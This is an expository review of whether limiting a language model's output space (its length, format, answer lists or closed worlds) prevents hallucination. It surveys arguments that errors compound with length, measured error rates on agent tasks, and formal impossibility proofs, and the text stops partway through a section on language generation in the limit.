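# Does limiting what a language model can say prevent hallucination? Output spaces, proofs and measured causes

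## What hallucination is, and the ways an output space can be bounded

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Their text is fluent and often correct, but some of it is false, and the false passages tend to read like the true ones. Researchers call such output hallucination. One explanation is that a model can produce a vast number of texts, and nearly all the possible responses to a question are wrong. On this view, a model with fewer responses to choose from should make fewer errors. Whether that follows depends on what counts as a hallucination and what is being limited.

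### How a model builds a response

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Every model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists (Barolo, 2026). Common words usually have their own token, while rare words and names consist of several.

Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's example, the text is "The study found that", and a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. Decoding is the step that picks one token from this distribution. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence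 token or reaches a maximum length.

The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

p(w₁w₂w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁w₂), and so on for longer texts.

If "participants" has a probability of 8% and "who" then has a probability of 50%, the pair has a probability of 4%. The probabilities multiply with each added word, so any particular long response, even a sensible one, has a very small probability.

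Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Most systems instead sample a token at random, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales them to sum to one, which turns the 8-to-6 lead of "participants" over "women" into 64 to 36. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, making unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Top-k and top-p sampling discard the least probable tokens before the draw.

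The probabilities come from training. Developers first run the model over a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, then adjusts the model's numerical weights to make that token more probable. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, which is about 2.5 for a probability of 8% and about 0.7 for 50%. The "correct" token is simply the one that came next in the training text, and the penalty has no separate term for whether the text is true.

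This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on demonstrations of good responses, then on pairs of responses labelled with the one people preferred, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests. These steps change the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but it still generates text one token at a time.

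### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or lacks support in the source it should be based on. Plausibility separates hallucinations from gibberish and spelling mistakes. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply the word more narrowly, to confident, plausible falsehoods.

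Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, which includes the question and any text supplied with it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. A reader can catch this error by comparing the two. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the outside world or the training data, and a reader can't detect them from the prompt alone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint of the 2026 work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title, and two also gave the wrong university.

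Authors differ on how to separate the two kinds, and on what counts as hallucination in the first place. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term's history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. It first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summarization then widened it to include any passage the source document didn't support, even if the passage was true. They called a hallucination "extrinsic" when the source could neither confirm nor contradict it, so an extrinsic hallucination wasn't necessarily false. The term came to cover factual errors in general only later, as models began to answer questions without a source document.

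Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject that last step in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination. They define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and treat factual accuracy as a separate matter. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is out of date, since the Paris games had taken place by then, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

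An answer can also be true but unfaithful to the prompt. If a prompt states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is correct, but *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) classifies it as an intrinsic hallucination. Liu and colleagues give another example, in which a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not.

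To fix this, they propose that anyone who measures hallucination state the standard explicitly by naming the reference world (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it available to the model, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. This test is strict, since a biography with thirty true claims and one invented date fails it.

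Reported hallucination rates mean little without such a standard. Türkoğlu cites an early comparison in which InstructGPT, a model post-trained with human feedback, had a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for its predecessor GPT-3. The researchers counted information that was absent from a supplied text, so the figures don't measure how often either model made false claims about the world when it had no text to work from.

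The broad definition of hallucination is better for judging whether limits on output prevent falsehood. The narrow definition of Bang and colleagues does not count outdated answers, even though they still misinform the people who rely on them. Their distinction remains useful for diagnosis, because outdated facts and invented ones need different fixes.

### Calibration

A model's probabilities can be trustworthy even when many of its answers are wrong. Calibration means that the probabilities a forecaster assigns match how often the forecasts come true. Kalai and colleagues use a standard example from the statistician Philip Dawid. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

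Suppose a model answers 200 questions, giving its answer a 90% probability on 100 of them and 60% on the rest. If it is calibrated, about 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are right, and about 50 in total are wrong. If only 70 answers in the first group were right, the model would be overconfident there. Calibration limits how misleading the probabilities are, but it doesn't limit the number of errors. A model that has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated. Each date gets a probability of 1/365 and would be right one time in 365, so a date drawn from this distribution is almost always wrong.

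Calibration can refer to the probabilities a model computes over its possible answers or to the ones it writes out, as in "I am 90% sure". A model can be calibrated in one sense and not in the other.

### Four things that "bounded" can mean

The output space for a prompt is the set of all responses a model can give to it. Proposals to bound this space can refer to very different measures.

The weakest is a limit on length, which every deployed model already has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page sets a maximum of 128,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives the same ceiling for that model and half as much for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A finite vocabulary and a finite length leave only finitely many strings, as Xu (2025) points out in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. The number is nonetheless enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens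 and 1,000 positions to fill, there are 100,000 choices at each position, which gives

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5000 strings.

Shorter strings add only about a thousandth of one percent to that total. The vocabulary size and length used in the sum are both modest by current standards. The vocabularies compared in *The African Language Tax* (2026) run from about 100,000 to 250,000 tokens, and 1,000 tokens is less than a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's output limit. A vocabulary of 200,000 and a length of 128,000 give a number with more than 678,000 digits. Most of these strings are gibberish, and some spell the same text with different tokens, but there are still far too many meaningful ones for anyone to list or check, so finiteness alone is a very weak restriction.

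A required format restricts the shape of a response. Programmers often need output that other software can read, such as a record with named fields. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists "structured outputs" among the supported features of its models. Software can enforce a format by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. How much this shrinks the output space depends on the format. A record with one free-text field of 100 tokens can still hold 10^500 different texts. A pattern of two digits, a hyphen and two digits allows 10,000 strings, and only 366 of them name a day of the year, counting 29 February.

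A fixed list of answers sets out every permitted response in advance. Examples are A, B, C or D on a multiple-choice test, "yes" or "no", and the names of the world's countries. The list's author decides whether to include a way to decline, such as "none of the above". A strict enough format amounts to a list, as with the calendar dates, but most formats in practical use are far less strict.

The fourth sense concerns the subject matter of the responses. A closed world contains a fixed, finite set of facts or tasks, and nothing outside it comes up. Liu and colleagues recommend games and simulated databases as test settings because the designers specify every fact, so nobody has to argue over whether a claim is true. Other authors use "closed world" differently. Xu uses it to mean that the regularities in past data still hold for future cases, which is an assumption more about stability than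 about size. In logic, the closed-world assumption is the rule that any statement missing from a knowledge base is false.

A closed world and a small output space do not imply each other. A model could write free prose about a game with a handful of rules and misdescribe them in countless ways. A model restricted to "yes" and "no" could be asked about anything, including future events. An argument about one kind of bound may not apply to another, so it matters which one an author means.

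### Well-formed and true

A response is well-formed if it fits the required format or list, whether or not it is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply in the form DD-MM only if the date was known. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers fit the format and name real days of the year, but they are false because the birthday is in autumn.

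The same prompt shows that a response can be true without being well-formed. "In autumn" would have been correct but would have broken the format. "I don't know" would also have broken the format, though it states nothing false about the birthday. Mathematical work on hallucination often counts abstentions, meaning refusals to answer, as valid. Kalai and colleagues, for example, divide plausible responses into errors and valid responses, and put abstentions among the valid ones. "Valid" in their theorems is therefore broader than "true", and neither term depends on format.

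The birthday prompt is about as tightly bounded as a factual question can be. The answer takes five characters, the format is explicit, and all the possible dates fit on one page. Leaving aside 29 February, 364 of the 365 candidates are still false for any given person, and Kalai and colleagues later use this count to derive a lower limit on the error rate. A large output space therefore cannot explain the three wrong dates. But one prompt given to one model in 2025 cannot show how much hallucination in general comes from the size of the output space. The remaining questions are which false outputs disappear when someone bounds the length, the format, the list of answers or the world of facts, and what causes the ones that remain.

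## The argument that large, high-dimensional output spaces produce false outputs

DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays even when its output space was small, but a large output space could still cause errors. This argument has three versions, based on the number of possible outputs, how real data are distributed among them, and the number of steps needed to produce an output.

### More possibilities than the data can settle

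*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) is a philosophy paper about generative models in science, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather. Their outputs have many interdependent parts, so the number of possible outputs is astronomical. For example, a protein is a chain of amino acids, and with 20 kinds of amino acid there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible chains of length 100. No realistic training set contains enough information to specify which regions of such a space correspond to real possibilities. Yet a generative model has to go beyond its training examples to do more than repeat them. It therefore produces some outputs in regions that the data barely constrain, and some of those will be wrong. Rathkopf concludes that even a massive increase in training data would not eliminate these errors.

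Rathkopf uses "hallucination" for an unintended misrepresentation that comes from the model's own generating process, so a falsehood copied from the training data is an error but not a hallucination. His argument covers models that produce a whole structure at once, and he leaves token-by-token text models to earlier proofs. The argument doesn't require an infinite output space. Rathkopf notes that even a text model's outputs are limited by factors such as its context window, the amount of text it can handle at one time.

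The argument's weak step is inferring frequent errors from the size of the output space, as spelling shows. There are 26^10, or about 141 trillion, strings of ten letters. Even a dictionary with 100,000 ten-letter words would contain only one in 1.4 billion of these strings, yet current models rarely misspell a common word. They don't have to learn separately whether each string is a word, because their training text repeats common words many times and regular patterns cover many of the others.

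Marking each of N outputs individually as right or wrong takes N bits, and no dataset could supply 10^130 bits. If a short rule separates the right outputs from the wrong ones, a modest number of examples may be enough to learn it. A birthday has only 365 options, but no rule leads from a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues make this contrast precise by relating generation to a classification problem. Rathkopf's argument therefore depends on how weakly the data constrain the answer, and they can constrain it weakly in a small space or strongly in a large one. His own example, AlphaFold 2, suggests this. Google DeepMind's model predicts a protein's folded structure from its amino-acid sequence. It did so with unprecedented accuracy after training on a tiny fraction of the 10^130 sequences, because folding follows physical regularities.

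### Errors in the gaps between examples

Rathkopf's geometric argument starts with how little of the output space the real possibilities occupy. Almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. Photographs of hands occupy a tiny part of the space of all grids, like a thin surface inside a large room, which mathematicians call a manifold. If the training data lie on several separate manifolds, a model that interpolates (moves smoothly from one to another) will sometimes land in a gap and produce something that doesn't exist.

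Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, observed this in small diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step it estimates the score function, which gives the direction in which data become more probable. Between two clusters of data, or modes, the true score function changes abruptly, because points on either side of the midpoint belong to different clusters. A neural network tends to learn a smoothed version of this change, so a point near the middle can end up between the clusters.

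The simplest experiment used single numbers. Aithal and colleagues drew 50,000 training numbers from three equally likely bell curves centered on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between neighboring centers is ten standard deviations from both. On average, 100 million draws from the true distribution would include less than one number more than six standard deviations from its center. Yet some of the trained model's 100 million samples fell in the gaps between the curves. A smaller share did so when the model had more training data or took more denoising steps. Moving the third center from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples in the wider gap. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbors.

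Generating samples with the true score function instead of the learned one eliminated the interpolated numbers. The range of possible outputs was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference. This kind of error also doesn't require many dimensions, since each output was a single number.

The effect also appeared in images. In one training set of 64-by-64-pixel images, a triangle, a square and a pentagon each had its own column and appeared half the time. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated ones did. If every pixel is either black or white, there are about 10^1233 possible images, nearly all of them noise, yet about 95% of the model's outputs avoided this error. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced some hands with missing or extra fingers.

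Aithal and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it has essentially zero probability under the distribution behind the training data. They found that the model's prediction of the finished sample fluctuated more for such outputs, and used this to filter them out. On the synthetic data, the filter removed 95–96% of hallucinations and kept 95–98% of the good samples. On about 130 images of hands they had labeled themselves, it removed 80% of hallucinations and kept 81% of the good samples.

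These results apply to text only by analogy. Aithal and colleagues ran no experiments on language models, which pick tokens from a fixed vocabulary with no token halfway between "March" and "June". Interpolation could still occur in a language model's internal representations, which are continuous. It did occur internally in the shapes experiment, where the network's representation of images with two squares lay between its representations of images with a single square at the top and images with a single square at the bottom. A language model that credited a scientist with a close colleague's prize might be making a similar error, but experiments on shapes and hands can't show that it is.

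### Errors that compound with length

The best-known version of the argument is about text. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, declared language models that generate one token after another "doomed". Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, was working at Meta at the time. He supposes that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

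P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With a per-token error rate e of 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. With e = 0.01, the probability is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, which is one answer in 23,000. The chance of a correct answer falls to one half at roughly 0.69/e tokens, which is about 690 tokens for e = 0.001 and 69 for e = 0.01. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

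The formula does not include vocabulary size. If the argument is right, it supports limiting length but gives no reason to expect much benefit from a required format or a fixed list of answers of the same length. Short answers are likely to be correct only if e is small. With e = 0.01, a ten-token answer would be correct about 90% of the time. But a model that doesn't know someone's birthday almost always gets it wrong, even though the date takes fewer than ten tokens.

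The 2024 slide did not mention that the errors must be independent. LeCun's slides from September 2025 did, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He had also called this condition "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). When Fridman suggested that true statements in the training data might pull a model back toward the truth, LeCun replied with a different argument. He said developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the set of all other possible prompts is enormous, and an unusual one can produce nonsense. This argument concerns the space of inputs, which limiting outputs does not shrink.

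Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Independence matters less than the other two. Let e_t be the probability that token t is the first to take the text outside the set of correct answers, given everything before it. The chance of success is then exactly

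(1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n),

however the errors depend on each other. This product shrinks exponentially if e_t stays above some fixed level. If e_t falls in proportion to 1/t, the product shrinks only as a power of n, which is far slower. The formula thus stands or falls with how the risk of a fatal error changes as the text grows.

The theoretical paper *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that next-token training can entirely avoid amplifying errors if the model can represent the true distribution. If it can't, there is a limit to how much efficient training algorithms can reduce the amplification.

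Allowing for corrections changes the result more drastically. A comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an early reply, pointed out that a language model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. Miranda proposes a model in which the text is either on track or off track. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of knocking the text off track and, once it is off, a 10% chance of bringing it back. The chance of being on track then levels off at 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, as the text gets longer. LeCun's formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 tokens for the same error rate. These recovery figures are illustrative, and Miranda reports no measurements. The corrected text also still contains the original mistake, which matters if a reader counts every claim and not just the final answer.

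Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the constant error rate instead. They argue that only a few "key" tokens, such as names, facts and logical connectives, carry a serious risk of error, and cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest are safe, it is correct with probability 0.99^90, or about 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token had that error rate. The probability still decays exponentially with length as long as key tokens remain 9% of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decay by assuming that key tokens become rarer as texts grow longer. They acknowledge that they have not fitted the model to data from a single benchmark.

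### What measurements show about compounding

Most direct tests use steps of a task rather than tokens. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

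Accuracy on each step also fell as the run went on, so the constant-rate formula was too optimistic for these models. This was partly because they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. In a separate test, GPT-5, which is no longer a recent model, added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under a constant error rate, that would mean about one fatal error per 10,000 steps.

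*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the independence formula with results from 19 models. The tasks involved requests to simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login and then retrieving a record. The study measured success on single subtasks, multiplied the rates to predict success on chains of 20, and ran the chains. The formula predicted 41.4%, and the models achieved 74.4%. These figures exclude two simulated environments in which no model completed the full chain; including them lowers the models' success rate to 60.9%.

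Part of the gap arises because the grading checked only the final subtask and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles the early part of an environment tends to handle the rest. In 77% of the failed runs, the model did the work correctly but then delivered a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two environments, whereas independent errors would have been spread more evenly.

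The best evidence for exponential decay came from longer software tasks. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Toby Ord showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's results fit a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed risk of failure for each minute of human working time. Under this model, the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated this ratio at between a quarter and a sixth.

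Later analyses modelled the chance of surviving to length t as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls over time if κ is smaller. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. A value of 0.7 would put the 80% length at a fifth of the 50% length, in line with METR's figure. Ord has since concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. But the same pattern can arise if every task has a constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others. The hard ones fail early, so the tasks still going are increasingly the easy ones, and the average hazard falls.

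Models can recover from their mistakes, but they often fail to. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps on two sets of multi-turn tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 runs in which AI agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often did not get back on course after the first one. It also adds a third state, irreversible failure, to the two-state model. With this state included, the chance of success again falls as tasks get longer, at a rate that depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its mistakes.

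Models now complete programs and computer-checked proofs that run to tens of thousands of tokens. If e were 0.001, the chance of getting through 50,000 tokens without a fatal error would be about 2 in 10^22, so the rate of fatal errors in this work must be far lower. One reason is that a compiler or proof checker reports faulty steps, and the model can try again. Miranda therefore suggests comparing models with and without such a checker, instead of asking whether token-by-token generation is bound to fail. Long proofs and programs refute the claim that compounding errors can't be fixed without a major redesign, but they are weaker evidence about a biography, where no program flags an invented date.

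### Filtering with outside knowledge

Rathkopf's conclusion also depends on checking outputs. He holds that scientists can draw reliable conclusions from a model that still hallucinates, provided they use independent knowledge of the subject to discard or flag faulty outputs.

His main case is AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, which uses diffusion to generate molecular structures. Some stretches of a protein have no stable shape, and the model can wrongly predict a compact one for them. Its developers greatly reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by adding training examples from an earlier model that represented these stretches as loose loops. AlphaFold 3 therefore also generates many candidate structures and ranks them, using error estimates from a trained component of the network and rules from biochemistry, such as a penalty for overlapping atoms. Users receive the top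 candidate with a confidence score for each region. The developers tested the scores on proteins outside the training set and confirmed that low scores identify the regions without a stable shape.

Rathkopf judges a filter against the real protein, not the training data. He objects to the filter of Aithal and colleagues because an output that falls between known examples may be a discovery. He acknowledges that scientists may be unable to build a reliable filter where they lack mature knowledge of the subject. That knowledge also has to be specific enough to distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. A rule against overlapping atoms, for example, removes impossible structures but can leave structures that are possible and still wrong.

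## Impossibility proofs that depend on infinitely many possible texts

A large output space can make errors likely without making them certain. Several researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that any language model must hallucinate. Most of their proofs assume infinitely many possible texts, but a deployed model can read and write only finitely many. Some of the conclusions fail when the number of possible texts is finite, while others hold almost unchanged.

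### A ground truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any string of text and always stops with an output. A ground truth function f gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. This definition covers more than plausible falsehoods, because it counts any output that differs from f's, including "I don't know".

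Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models in rows and the possible questions in columns, then fill in each model's answers. With yes-or-no questions, the top corner of the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | … |
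| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no | … |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** | … |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes | … |

The ground truth reverses each answer on the diagonal. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. More training doesn't help, because every stage of a model's training has its own row.

For f to be computable, a program must be able to produce the list of models. A program can do this for models whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, and Xu and colleagues place all current language models in this group. No program can list all computable functions that always stop, so Xu and colleagues handle the general case one model at a time. For any computable model, some computable ground truth makes it fail on infinitely many inputs.

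The proof starts with the models and builds a formal world in which they fail, rather than finding a question about the actual world that a given model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but they don't show that the diagonal gives the true answer to any question people ask.

They also name some concrete tasks that models don't have time to complete. One is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2^n steps. Limiting the output's length doesn't remove this problem. For n = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, far too many to fit in 128,000 tokens. A model could truthfully reply that the list is too long, but the formal definition would count that reply as a hallucination.

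The diagonal proof needs only two possible answers, so it still holds when answers are restricted to a short list. In one version, Xu and colleagues train a model on examples of an ordering and then ask it whether one item comes before another, so every correct answer is "yes" or "no".

Restricting the questions affects the impossibility proof. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer keys. For any list of 1,023 models, at least one key differs from every model's answers, so if that key is correct, every model makes at least one mistake. But if the list includes a model for every key, one of them is right whatever the truth is. The only result that always holds is the trivial one that, for any single model, one can describe a world in which its answers are wrong.

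### Infinitely many failures with almost no probability

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) first strengthens the diagonal result by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. The correct answer to question i is the first string that differs from the answers that models 1 to i give to it. Model 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question. No program can compute this ground truth, because that program would be in the list of models and its answers would have to differ from themselves.

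This construction uses more and more different answers, but "yes" and "no" are enough if there are infinitely many questions. The ground truth can contradict model 1, then models 1 and 2, then models 1, 2 and 3, and so on, using a new question for each contradiction. Every model then fails infinitely often.

Suzuki and colleagues argue that such results have little practical meaning, because an infinite set of failures can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question i with probability (1/2)^i, so question 1 has probability 1/2 and question 2 has probability 1/4. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

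They prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, whatever the ground truth. The theorem has conditions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There are enough training examples. To know in advance how many are enough, developers also need a bound on how often long questions occur.

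The proof uses a program that only memorizes. It stores the training pairs, repeats the stored answer when it recognizes a question, and otherwise returns an empty string. This requires an impractical amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4.4 × 10^28 strings of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with question length. They don't predict this for real models, which can use regularities in language that the theorem leaves out.

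Their reply to the diagonal proofs is convincing, because counting failures does not measure how often users encounter them. They conclude that hallucinations in practice must come from the data or the algorithm. Their argument does not establish how close any existing training method can get to a hallucination rate of zero.

A finite space can't contain infinitely many failures, but the training data may still cover too little of it. The theorem behind the worst case also holds for finite sets. Suppose the training data cover at most half of a set of equally likely yes-or-no questions, and the answers follow no pattern. The model must guess on at least half of the questions and gets half of those guesses wrong on average, so its average error rate is at least 1/4. With 365 possible answers instead of two, the same calculation gives a minimum error rate of 1/2 × 364/365, or about 49.9%.

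### Complete tables and open worlds

Bowen Xu, who was not involved in the diagonal proof, objects to its use of infinity. He argues that because real inputs and outputs are finite in number, a training set could contain every case with enough data and resources, and a model could in theory avoid all errors. He also argues that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer.

The finite table shows that errors are not mathematically necessary, but nobody could build it. Even with inputs limited to 1,000 tokens, it would need about 10^5000 rows, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Someone would also have to know the right answer for each row.

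Xu nevertheless believes that hallucination is inevitable, for a different reason. He assumes an open world, in which an intelligent system faces tasks that nobody specified in advance and a future that may not resemble the past. He separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorization, a model contradicts facts in its training data. Developers can in principle correct this because those facts are finite. In false generalization, several rules fit the past and the model adopts one that fails on a new case. Xu illustrates the risk with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. A separate program trained to detect hallucinations would have the same weakness, because it would also encounter new cases.

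The conclusion of this philosophical argument is stronger than its premises allow. Finite experience can't guarantee that a generalization is correct, but that doesn't mean a model must state something false, since it could abstain on every unfamiliar question. Xu replies that such a system would be little better than a database. A model that is told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2.

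The open-world argument applies fully even when a model must choose from a fixed list of answers. "Will this bridge be open tomorrow?" has only two possible answers, but records of past days can't guarantee that the model will choose the right one. Limiting the world the questions cover would help, for example by asking only about a game whose rules and facts never change.

### Abstention and questions that no program can settle

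Abstaining also gets around the diagonal proofs. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) studies how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. The system can answer "yes", answer "no" or abstain, and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination.

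The result relies on pairs of sets that no program can tell apart. Let A be the statements that a standard theory of arithmetic can prove, and B the statements it can refute. A and B are computably inseparable, which means that no program that always stops can output "yes" for everything in A and never output "yes" for anything in B. A system that answered every question from both sets correctly would do this, so no such system exists. Any system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on infinitely many statements that have a proof or a refutation. If there were only finitely many, a lookup table could supply the missing answers.

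A program could check every possible proof in turn, and it would eventually settle any statement in A or B. But if the theory can neither prove nor refute a statement, the program would search forever, and no program can recognize all such statements.

This limit does not apply to some theories. In Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, a program can determine whether any statement is true. But Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli point out that the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement, so any model whose running time grows only exponentially must still fail on some statements.

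Imamura's result shows that a tiny output space does not prevent hallucination when there are infinitely many questions. If questions have a maximum length, there are finitely many statements, and a table of correct answers exists for them. But no single program can produce the correct table for every maximum length, because such a program could separate A from B.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, AAAI-26) combines several limits into a hierarchy. Its diagonal proof covers models that assign probabilities to outputs. For each model, the proof picks a question and defines the truth so that the model's most probable answer is wrong. If there are N possible outputs, the model gives this wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/N. This bound requires a finite output space and becomes stronger as the space shrinks. It is 25% for four answers and practically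 zero for 10^5000 texts. Because the truth is chosen to contradict the model, the bound doesn't show that short lists of possible answers cause hallucination.

The next limit in the hierarchy comes from the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will ever stop. No program can answer this correctly for all programs, although a table of correct answers exists for programs up to any fixed length. The last limit is a model's finite capacity to store information, which doesn't depend on infinity.

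Wang and colleagues describe two ways around the impossibility result. One is to connect the model to an oracle, an idealized source that returns the correct answer to any query. The oracle represents retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The proof that this prevents hallucination is short, because the model only has to repeat what the oracle returns. A real database, however, can be incomplete or wrong. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on invented scientific facts. With retrieval, it answered about 98.6% of questions correctly, but only 76.5% after they corrupted 15% of the data.

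The other route is continual learning, which changes the model's weights to store new facts. This can raise the model's capacity but can't solve the halting problem. Alone, continual learning reached about 81% accuracy and made the model forget some earlier knowledge. Combined with retrieval, it reached about 96.5%, and 92.3% with corrupted data.

### Producing new valid text from examples

The results so far concern answers to given questions. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) instead studies an algorithm that can choose what to say. A "language" here is any set of valid strings, such as all grammatical sentences. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in an order designed to mislead. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string it hasn't yet seen, and it isn't told whether that string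 is valid. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs belong to K.

They prove that one algorithm can succeed for every countable list of languages, meaning any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because identifying K from examples is impossible for many such lists.

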